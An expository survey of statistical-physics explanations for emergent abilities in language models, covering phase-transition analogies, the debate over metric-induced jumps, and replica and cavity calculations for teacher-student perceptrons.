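# Statistical physics accounts of emergent abilities and sharp capability transitions

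## What an emergent ability is and what physicists mean by a phase transition

An emergent ability of a neural network is one that smaller networks lack and larger ones have. The term comes from research on large language models, networks that are trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text and that also learn arithmetic, translation and other tasks in the process. Some of these abilities seem to appear abruptly as the models grow, while the models' average error in predicting text falls smoothly. Physicists use the theory of phase transitions to explain abrupt changes in systems with very many parts, and they have applied it to networks that learn since the 1980s. Their calculations explain sharp changes in simplified networks, but researchers still dispute how far the explanations apply to language models.

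### The definition of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. This conclusion needs a further argument, because the definition only compares existing models, and a quantity can be zero in small systems and still follow a known law. In their plots, accuracy stays near random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it. They call this change a phase transition, a term they borrow from physics.

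One of their examples is short arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. The scores of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family, stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, also called weights) and about 2.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance on it even at their largest sizes, around 5 × 10²³ operations, but Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

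Both thresholds are specific to the models of that time, because the scale at which an ability appears depends on a model's architecture and training as well as on the ability. Wei and colleagues list fourteen tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance although GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Better training data may be the reason, but nobody ran the expensive comparison that would settle it. The ability to follow written instructions after extra training first appeared at 68 billion parameters, and another group soon obtained similar behaviour at 11 billion with a different architecture.

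Not everyone accepts a steep curve as the mark of emergence. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as the physicist Philip Anderson understood it. The 2022 definition draws on his 1972 essay "More Is Different". They look instead for a compact internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without referring to individual weights. Other critics argue that the jumps come from how benchmarks score answers.

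### Three axes and one smooth loss

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which a tiny change to the weights would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights a short step that way. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A single number, the seed, fixes both, so two runs that differ only in their seed start from different weights and use the data in a different order.

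Researchers report abrupt changes with model size, amount of data, and training time. When model size varies, each point on the curve is a separate network with its own training run. When the number of training examples varies, the architecture stays fixed. Wei and colleagues cite work in which a model learns a rule of syntax once the relevant examples pass a threshold frequency, at constant model size and compute. When training time varies, all the points are snapshots of one run. The best-known example of abrupt change during training is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later.

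Language-model studies tend to mix these axes. Most of the 2022 plots have training compute on the horizontal axis, and compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Many model families of the period used the same amount of text at every size, so there was no separate data axis to plot. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore asks that anyone claiming emergence state the quantity that varies, the distribution of test questions and the scoring rule. Changing any one of them may change the shape of the curve.

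The loss behaves quite differently from the abilities. To a good approximation it follows a power law,

L(s) = L∞ + c · s^(−α),

where s is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, L∞ is a floor, and c and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Every tenfold increase in s shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor, 10^(−α). Wei and colleagues cite such curves over more than seven orders of magnitude. A power law has no preferred scale: nothing in the formula marks 10²² operations as different from 10²¹. Whatever singles out the scale at which three-digit addition starts to work, the total loss does not show it.

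### A magnet

*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) uses the Ising model, a simplified magnet, as its standard example of a phase transition. Each site of a lattice carries a spin σ of +1 or −1. Two neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree, and the coupling J sets the size of the difference. Heat flips spins at random. At high temperature these flips keep the spins disordered, and the average spin, called the magnetisation m, is zero. Below a critical temperature most spins point the same way, which can be either direction, and m is positive or negative. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that the experimenter varies. Magnetisation is the order parameter, a measured quantity whose magnitude is near zero on one side of the transition and clearly above zero on the other.

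A short calculation shows where the order comes from. A single spin in a magnetic field has the average value tanh h, as *Theories of Matter* (2010) derives, where h is the field divided by the temperature and tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. In a magnet the field on a spin comes from its z neighbours. Mean-field theory puts the average spin m in place of each neighbour, which makes the field zJm, and m must then satisfy

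m = tanh(zJm / T).

For temperatures T above zJ, the only solution is m = 0. Below zJ, two more solutions appear, one positive and one negative. Close to the threshold, both satisfy m² ≈ 3(a − 1)/a³, where a = zJ/T, so the magnitude of m grows from zero as the square root of the distance from the critical temperature. The approximation is crude. It predicts a transition in a one-dimensional chain of spins, where, as McKenzie points out, none exists, but it gets the qualitative picture right on a square lattice.

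This transition is continuous, meaning that m rises from zero without a jump, but it is steep. In the mean-field formula, m is already about one half at a temperature nine per cent below the critical one, so anyone who measured at widely spaced temperatures would report a jump. The language models of 2022 were also widely spaced in size, with PaLM going from 62 to 540 billion parameters in one step.

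In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. When water boils at fixed pressure, for example, its density drops suddenly. Either state can persist for a while past the transition point, as when clean water stays liquid below its freezing point, which physicists call metastability. A jump does not necessarily mean that something qualitatively new has appeared. McKenzie notes that a liquid can become a gas without any discontinuity if it follows a different path through pressure and temperature, and that some materials acquire new properties through a smooth crossover.

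### Why a strict transition needs an infinite system

A magnet of N spins has 2^N possible arrangements, and its thermodynamic properties all follow from a sum with one term for each arrangement. Each term is a smooth function of temperature, so any finite sum of them is smooth too. The properties of a finite magnet can therefore change steeply with temperature, but a true kink or jump can appear only as N goes to infinity. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) states that phase transitions "are solely a property of infinite systems". *Less is Different* (2011) adds that the general argument is not a rigorous theorem and that there are efforts to build a theory of transitions in finite systems.

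The rounding of a transition is too small to see in a piece of iron with some 10²³ atoms, but it matters in a simulated network, which may have only a few hundred units. Zhao applies this idea to machine learning by describing a family of smooth ability curves that approach a sharp step as the models grow. The transition then has a width, which should shrink with size at a definite rate. Physicists measure that rate to distinguish a rounded transition from a curve that is merely steep.

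### Teacher and student

To apply these ideas to learning, physicists need a problem with a known answer, which the teacher-student model provides. A teacher network with known weights labels the data, and a student network must recover those weights from the labelled examples alone. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) describes a perceptron version in which the teacher has N weights Jᵢ*, each randomly +1 or −1. The teacher receives random inputs ξ, subtracts a fixed threshold from ΣJᵢ*ξᵢ, and outputs the sign of the result. The student sees M such inputs with their labels.

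The natural order parameter is the overlap, q = (1/N) ΣJᵢJᵢ*, where Jᵢ are the student's weights. The overlap is near zero for a student that guesses, and so gets half the weights right, and one for a perfect student. The control parameter is the number of examples per weight, α = M/N, which stays fixed as N goes to infinity. Zdeborová and Krzakala describe two thresholds in many problems of this type. Below α_c, the data hold too little information for any method to succeed, while above α_s, efficient algorithms succeed. If there is a gap between the thresholds, the examples within it suffice in principle, but the answer is much harder to compute. They link this hard region to the metastability of first-order transitions.

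Small changes to the model can alter the type of transition. In *Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024), the units interact in groups of p, and the onset of learning is continuous for p = 2 and first-order for p ≥ 3. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) studies a teacher and student that are both Boltzmann machines, networks of randomly switching units that learn a probability distribution, and finds an onset that appears to be continuous. The same model has a phase in which the student freezes into configurations unrelated to the teacher's. Another order parameter, which measures only how frozen the student is, rises in this phase while the student's performance stays at zero. Evidence that a network has settled into some structure is therefore weak evidence that it has learned the task.

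### Where the comparison is loose

The correspondences run roughly as follows.

| Role | Magnet | Teacher-student model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control parameter | Temperature | Examples per weight | Parameters, data or training steps |
| Size that goes to infinity | Number of spins | Number of weights | Number of parameters, which is often the control parameter too |
| Order parameter | Magnetisation | Overlap with the teacher | Accuracy above chance, as a stand-in |
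| Source of disorder | Heat | A temperature that the theorist assigns to the weights | Randomness of the training batches |

Temperature is the least literal of these, since it is a device for calculation. *A statistical physics approach to learning curves for the Inverse Ising problem* (2017) follows the usual procedure, which gives each setting of the student's weights a probability that falls exponentially with its loss, computes the order parameters at some temperature, and lets the temperature go to zero at the end. The random batches of stochastic gradient descent disturb the weights somewhat as heat disturbs spins, but the strength of the disturbance depends on the current weights, and training usually stops long before anything like equilibrium. The student in Zdeborová and Krzakala's review weighs all possible answers by their probability given the data instead of using gradient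 descent, so a threshold for that student need not be the threshold for a trained network.

Size also complicates the comparison with phase transitions. A magnet's temperature determines which side of the transition it is on, and making the magnet larger sharpens the transition. When language-model researchers plot accuracy against the number of parameters, that number plays the role of both temperature and size, so they can't separate crossing a threshold from sharpening it. The right order parameter is also unclear. A language model has no teacher whose weights researchers could compare with its own, and McKenzie observes that researchers have yet to agree on measures that show clear discontinuities.

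### Foreseeing order from disorder

Above its critical temperature, a magnet has no magnetisation without an external field, so extrapolating from measurements there would predict zero magnetisation at lower temperatures too. But the magnet does respond to a weak external field b. Adding b to the mean-field equation and keeping only terms linear in m and b gives m ≈ b/(T − zJ). The susceptibility, m/b, therefore grows without limit as T falls towards zJ. An experimenter could measure m at a few temperatures well above the transition, plot b/m against T, and extend the straight line to zero to find where the magnetic state begins, without having observed that state. This method can fail for a first-order transition, because the jump can come while the susceptibility is still finite.

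Prediction has been less successful with language models. When GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept GPT-3's basic design and could do the task once it was large enough. McKenzie finds such surprises unremarkable because physicists have found most new states of matter by accident, even in systems they understand far better. The question is whether an ability can be predicted from networks that lack it. That would require a measurable quantity that behaves like the warm magnet's susceptibility, and someone would have to know which quantity to measure before the ability appears.

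## Whether the jumps in language-model benchmarks come from the metric

Searching for early signs of an ability makes sense only if the model itself changes abruptly when its score jumps. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that in many published cases the model improves steadily and the scoring rule makes the improvement look sudden. Berti and colleagues recount that the team behind BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, had already noticed in 2022 that some jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed the idea as a formula and tested its predictions. Critics reply that the smoother scores can measure the wrong thing and that some abrupt changes persist under them.

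### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose that a model's loss on the tokens of an answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, with no floor: ℓ(N) = (c/N)^a, where c and a are positive constants. Since ℓ is −log p, the probability of getting a token right is p = exp(−ℓ), which rises smoothly towards one as the model grows. Many benchmarks give credit only for an exact match, in which all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

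accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L · (c/N)^a).

A less strict metric is the token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If we count only replacements, its average is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

| Probability that a token is right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 |
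|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the first row to the second, the model's errors per ten-token answer fall from five to two, but its exact-match score reaches only 0.11. Removing the remaining two errors raises the score by almost 0.8.

Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.5 should answer about one ten-token question in a thousand correctly, so it will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. On 10,000 questions, the same model would get about ten right, and the ability would not appear absent. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers have tested few large models, so the upper part of the curve has few data points.

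The formula also assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is not true. The exact-match score depends on how the errors are distributed across questions. If a model gets every token right on half of the questions and 60 per cent of tokens right on the other half, its average p is 0.8, but its exact-match score on ten-token answers is about 0.50 instead of the 0.11 that the formula predicts. A curve that follows p^L closely therefore suggests that the questions are of similar difficulty for the model.

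On the logarithmic size axis that these plots use, a longer answer length L shifts the curve to the right without making it steeper. The shift is a factor of L^(1/a) in model size, and it lengthens the stretch where the score is close to zero. The steepness depends on a. Raising the score from 10 to 90 per cent takes a 22-fold increase in parameters if a = 1 and a 480-fold increase if a = 0.5, which few people would call a jump.

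Published scores for three-digit addition allow a rough check. Berti and colleagues quote accuracies of 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Putting these into the formula gives a ≈ 0.8 between the two smaller models and a ≈ 0.9 between the two larger ones, so a single smooth power law fits one of the best-known examples of a jump fairly well. But three points are weak evidence, and the argument depends on the loss on the answer tokens falling smoothly. The smooth curve for total loss doesn't show that it does, because arithmetic is a tiny part of the text over which total loss is averaged.

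Multiple-choice tests distort the scores in another way. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a shift in that probability from 0.24 to 0.26 can change the grade from 0 to 1. Zhao writes the general case as P(Z > τ), the probability that a hidden continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ. The grade on a single question is a step function, but the average over a benchmark is steep only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. Explaining a jump in the average therefore still requires explaining why they cross together.

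### Three tests of the argument

For their first test, Schaeffer and colleagues queried four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, performance showed the familiar jump under exact match but improved gradually when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance. With a larger set of test questions, all the models scored above chance even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as expected from p^L.

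Berti and colleagues are not persuaded. The plot with the extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look gentle, and Schaeffer and colleagues judge its match with the formula by eye, without error bounds. A logarithmic axis is a sensible way to show that small models score above zero, as predicted, but it does not make the rise in accuracy any smaller. The four models also leave a 26-fold gap between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and changing the scoring rule cannot show whether models improve gradually or abruptly within that gap.

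The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues used an existing "emergence score", which divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by a typical step between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared step). At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence on any task. Only four metrics appeared in Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, and two of them, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases. This concentration would be weak evidence if BIG-Bench scored nearly every task with those two metrics alone, so the argument depends heavily on their observation that the benchmark often applies several metrics to the same task.

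The cut-off for the emergence score is also open to dispute. Berti and colleagues say it was 100, and they give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Dividing the range, 85, by the typical step, 10, gives an emergence score of 8.5. This is far below the cut-off, although most readers would see a jump between the last two models.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored BIG-Bench's published outputs from LaMDA, a Google model family. They replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities the model gives to the options, and the jumps disappeared. The comparison covers only four tasks, and Berti and colleagues note that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump under the original metric either.

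In the third test, they deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where no one had reported emergent abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the count rose sharply at a certain size. They got a similar curve from transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by counting a sequence of handwritten characters as correct only if the network classified every character correctly.

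These experiments prove that a thresholded score can jump without a jump in the network, but they don't show how often this happens in language models. The paper says in its limitations section that large models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the published claims appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was less careful in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), where he said, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

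### Scores that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

The most substantial reply is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, the points from all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model trained on more text did as well as a larger model with the same loss. When they plotted the scores against training compute, the three models followed different curves on most tasks.

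On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams; C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart; GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models did no better than random guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.11 for the actual next token. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the delay, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks are harder.

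To test whether the metric caused the jumps, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The first also stayed at chance level until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not real progress on the task, for reasons that are also relevant to the LaMDA result. They propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss but present in models with lower loss.

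This is good evidence against the view that the flat stretch on MMLU only reflects a coarse grading rule, but it is weaker evidence for a jump, because the scores climb gradually after the threshold. A physicist would sooner compare a bend like this to a continuous transition than to a first-order one. Du and colleagues applied the continuous measures only to the two multiple-choice exams. They scored the mathematical problems by exact match of a final answer that the model reached through several written steps, the kind of task where the p^L argument is strongest. The four thresholds are also not independent, since one benchmark is a translation of another.

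The figure of 2.2 applies only to these experiments, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens. Two models with equal loss can also have different abilities. Berti and colleagues cite Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly on downstream tasks after the data distribution changed.

An average score can also stay flat while performance on different questions moves in opposite directions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) groups the questions in a benchmark by difficulty, using the answers of models below the emergence threshold, and scores each group with a continuous metric related to the Brier score. As model size increases, performance on the easiest questions rises, falls, and then rises steadily, while performance on the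 hardest questions falls and then rises. These trends can offset each other in the average, and the apparent jump comes where both groups start to improve. In such a case, performance was already changing with size among the smaller models, and grouping the questions by difficulty would have shown it.

### What partial credit rewards

Anyone who replaces exact match with a continuous score has to decide what counts as getting closer to the right answer. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the sum 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each differ from 21 in one digit, so token edit distance gives them the same score, although 22 is off by one and 11 by ten. Berti and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the correct sum is 9,724 and the model answers 2,724, which is one edit away but off by 7,000.

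Numerical distance would be no better in general, because a model could score well by estimating the rough size of a sum without being able to add. Token edit distance has a similar weakness. It counts surplus tokens, so a small model that stops writing seven digits when the answer has four improves its score, though it has learned only how long the answer should be. For almost any model, someone can find a quantity that changes smoothly as the model grows, so a smooth metric is not evidence against an abrupt change in the ability to add. But Schaeffer and colleagues did not choose token edit distance arbitrarily. It roughly tracks 1 − p, which should change smoothly if their explanation is right, so it is a reasonable test of that explanation even though it measures arithmetic poorly.

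Du and colleagues make the corresponding argument for multiple-choice questions. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, over all the options:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²,

where n is the number of questions, yᵢⱼ is 1 if option j is the correct answer to question i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to that option. Lower scores are better. Take a test with four options, each of which is correct equally often. A model that always puts its full probability on option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. The score has halved, and neither model has used the question at all. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the level of guessing and disregard any improvement above it. On MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier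 score only fell below 0.75 once the loss had passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues read the LaMDA result in the same way. They think Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier scores in that plot by the number of options, because the scores are so low. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four, and 0.16 on the task with five, and only the largest LaMDA model does better than guessing. The smooth curves would then mostly show smaller models becoming less confident in answers that were no better than guesses. This reading depends on the scores having been divided, but the general point about the guessing baseline does not.

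Another continuous measure is the probability of the correct option by itself. Xia and colleagues (2023) found that the correct option's perplexity, which falls as its probability rises, improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues object that the wrong options can become more probable at the same time. For example, a model might at first give each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.01, because most of its probability is on other tokens, and later give each of them 0.25. Its loss on the correct letter would fall from 4.6 to 1.4, even though it still gave that letter no more probability than the others. Xia and colleagues had themselves observed that the perplexities of correct and incorrect options both fell for most of training and only separated towards the end.

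Schaeffer has since adopted part of this argument. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows that a multiple-choice score depends on how probability moves among a few specific wrong options as well as on how much the correct one receives, so forecasting the score requires predicting both.

Defenders of emergence sometimes choose unsuitable metrics too. A score that gives partial credit need not change linearly with the underlying error rate. Wei and colleagues compared several scoring rules in 2022 and found that some tasks, such as translating from French and converting words into phonetic symbols, showed a jump even with partial credit. Berti and colleagues count this against the metric explanation and mention a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, which scores a translation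 by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word translation because it contains no sequence of four words. In their simulations, BLEU drops sharply when the error rate per token rises from 0.05 to 0.1.

### Newer evidence

Some recent studies avoid benchmark scores. Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, trained models on web text mixed with a small proportion of invented biographies. Below a critical proportion, a model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after thousands of repetitions of each fact. Above it, the model began to learn them. A similar threshold appeared when the researchers varied model size. The transitions were also visible in the validation loss, which has no cut-off and doesn't require a whole answer to be right, so the metric can't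 be the cause. Because the biographies were artificial and separate from the rest of the data, the experiment shows that such transitions can occur in language models, but not how many of the 2022 examples were of this kind.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows small models during training and reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary use. Because several measures agree, it is less likely that one of them created the break. However, these statistics describe how a model writes, which can change without a change in what the model can do. Experiments with repeated training runs also count against the explanation that the metric alone creates the jumps, because successful and unsuccessful runs form separate clusters even under a continuous score.

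The largest survey, by contrast, found no sharp transition on any of its twelve benchmarks. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, all from a public leaderboard. Scores changed continuously with size, sometimes in waves, and gains levelled off or became erratic above about 7 billion parameters on the easier set and 84 billion on the harder one. But the models came from many developers, with different training data and methods. If each family improved abruptly at its own size, the average over all of them would still be gradual. The survey is therefore strong evidence that these abilities don't appear at one universal size, but it provides rather little evidence about how scores change within one family.

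How researchers prompt a model can matter as much as how they score its answers. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Lu and colleagues (2023) of 22 tasks and four model families. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks, one that depended on memory and one on grammar. A jump on the other tasks may therefore come from a general ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Zhao accordingly recommends removing the examples, varying the prompts and separating easy questions from hard ones, as well as changing the metric.

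Few of the original claims have gone through all these checks, and according to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have also not been tested for an internal mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases. It lists abrupt changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. It describes telling which changes in behaviour come from a change in the model's internal mechanism as an unsolved problem.

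## Replica, cavity and dynamical mean-field calculations

In a teacher-student model, the choice of metric is less of a problem, because theorists can calculate how closely the student's weights match the teacher's. But the answer depends on which random examples the student saw. Physicists faced this same difficulty with spin glasses, magnets whose couplings are random, and found ways to calculate the behaviour of a typical large sample without solving any particular one. The replica method averages over all possible data sets, the cavity method calculates how a large system responds to gaining or losing one variable, and dynamical mean-field theory follows the system through training.

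The standard example is the binary perceptron, the earlier teacher-student problem with N weights of ±1 and αN examples, but without a threshold, so that a label is just the sign of the teacher's weighted sum. The student's generalisation error, the probability that it mislabels a new input, depends only on its overlap q with the teacher:

ε = arccos(q)/π.

This is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by π. It equals one half for a student that guesses and zero for a perfect one.

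### Energy against entropy

The calculation is easiest for a very noisy student. Kinzel, in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, gives the student's weights a temperature T in the usual way and takes the number of training examples it gets wrong as the loss. When T is large, and α is large in proportion, the student minimises

f(q) = α · arccos(q)/π − T · S(q),

S(q) = −((1 + q)/2) ln((1 + q)/2) − ((1 − q)/2) ln((1 − q)/2).

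The entropy S(q) is the logarithm of the number of weight vectors with overlap q, divided by N. The error term favours students close to the teacher, while the entropy term favours low overlap because far more weight vectors have it.

A perfect student has f = 0. With few examples, f has a negative minimum at some lower overlap, so the equilibrium student is imperfect. At α/T ≈ 1.70 this minimum rises to f = 0, at an overlap of about 0.58, and the equilibrium error drops from 30 per cent to zero. The local minimum disappears only at α/T ≈ 2.08, which physicists call the spinodal. Until then, a student that starts uncorrelated with the teacher gets stuck in it.

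At α/T ≈ 1.70 the imperfect minimum still has nonzero curvature, so the student's susceptibility is finite and does not indicate that the jump is near.

The jump depends on the weights being discrete. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found a discontinuous transition to perfect generalisation for discrete weights. When the weights are continuous and the training error is a smooth function of them, the generalisation error eventually falls as the inverse of the number of examples.

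### Why theorists average a logarithm

Now remove the noise and let Z be the number of students that agree with every example. The teacher is always one of them. The obvious way to find out when the others disappear is to calculate their average number. There are about exp(N·S(q)) students with overlap q, and each agrees with all αN examples with probability (1 − arccos(q)/π)^(αN). The average number therefore grows or shrinks exponentially with N according to the sign of

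S(q) + α ln(1 − arccos(q)/π).

For α above 1.448, this is negative at every q below one. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that the expected number of rival students vanishes above this value and grows exponentially below it. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, had already proved that at 2.0821 examples per weight, the teacher is almost certainly the only perceptron that fits all the examples.

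Below 1.448 the average is misleading because rare data sets can dominate it. If one data set in e^(0.1N) leaves e^(0.2N) rivals and the rest leave none, the average number of rivals is e^(0.1N). Rare data sets affect the average of ln Z far less, and (ln Z)/N approaches the same value for almost every data set as N grows. Physicists therefore average ln Z, which they call the quenched average, and call the logarithm of the average Z annealed.

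The quenched calculation gives a threshold of about 1.245, as reported in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025). *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) gives 1.249, a difference too small to matter here. Exponentially many students are consistent with the labels below the threshold, but only the teacher is above it. The threshold cannot be lower than one, because each label supplies at most one bit and determining the teacher takes N bits.

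### The replica method

Averaging a logarithm directly is hard, so the replica method uses the identity

ln Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

For a whole number n, Zⁿ counts groups of n students, or replicas, that all agree with the same examples. When N is large, the weighted sums that the teacher and the n students compute for a random input are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps between the weight vectors. Averaging over the examples first therefore removes them and leaves an integral over a small table of overlaps, with an integrand of the form exp(N·G). The stationary point of G determines the integral's value. The last step extends the formula from whole numbers n to n = 0.

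To take that step, the theorist has to guess the form of the table. The replica-symmetric guess gives every pair of students the same overlap. In the teacher-student problem there is a good reason for it: if the student knows how the teacher's weights were drawn and how the labels arise, the teacher is statistically just another student consistent with the data. The overlap between two students therefore equals the overlap between a student and the teacher. For the binary perceptron, the formula in Barbier and colleagues' 2017 paper becomes

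f(q, r) = E ln cosh(r + √r · z) − r(1 + q)/2 + α Ψ(q).

Here z is a standard Gaussian variable, E averages over it, r measures how much evidence the examples give about each weight, and Ψ(q) is the average log-probability of a label for a student with overlap q. Minimising over r and then maximising over q gives the typical value of (ln Z)/N − ln 2. The ln 2 term appears because the calculation gives each of the 2^N students a prior probability of 2^(−N), and adding it back gives the entropy of the surviving students. For the imperfect solution, this entropy falls as α grows and reaches zero at the threshold, where q = 1 becomes the dominant solution.

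Replica symmetry can fail when there is no teacher. In the storage problem, the task is to find how many random labels a perceptron with ±1 weights can reproduce. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, report that the replica-symmetric solution of Gardner and Derrida gives a capacity of 4/π ≈ 1.27 labels per weight, which is impossible because N binary weights cannot store more than N random bits. The solution's entropy also becomes negative above 0.83 labels per weight, which would mean that fewer than one weight vector reproduces the labels. The usual test, which checks whether small departures from symmetry grow, detects no problem until 1.015.

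Krauth and Mézard therefore used one step of replica symmetry breaking, dividing the replicas into groups with a larger overlap inside a group than between groups. In their solution, the overlap inside each group is exactly one, so each group has frozen into effectively a single weight vector, and the capacity is 0.83. At capacity, the overlap between groups is only 0.56, so the last solutions are still far apart when they disappear. Simulations of small systems at the time gave a capacity of 0.75 ± 0.05. Krauth and Mézard said only that their answer might be exact, and proving it took more than three decades. Ding and Sun proved a lower bound in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), and Huang proved a matching upper bound in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024), both assuming certain numerical conditions. Others have since verified those conditions, according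 to Li and Schoenbach's *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026).

### The cavity method

The cavity method reaches the same equations without the limit n → 0, and it also yields an algorithm. Imagine the teacher-student perceptron with weight i missing. For each example, the other weights predict the label, and the mismatch with the true label gives a residual. The residuals can't depend on the i-th input coordinates, because nothing in the reduced system used them. Now put weight i back. The evidence about it is a sum over αN examples of residual times input coordinate, divided by √N. By the central limit theorem this sum is Gaussian. After rescaling, its mean is r times the teacher's weight and its variance is r, so the student's best estimate has the average overlap

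q = E tanh(r + √r · z).

Removing one example instead of one weight gives r = 2αΨ′(q). This equation and the one from removing a weight are also the conditions for a stationary point of the replica formula.

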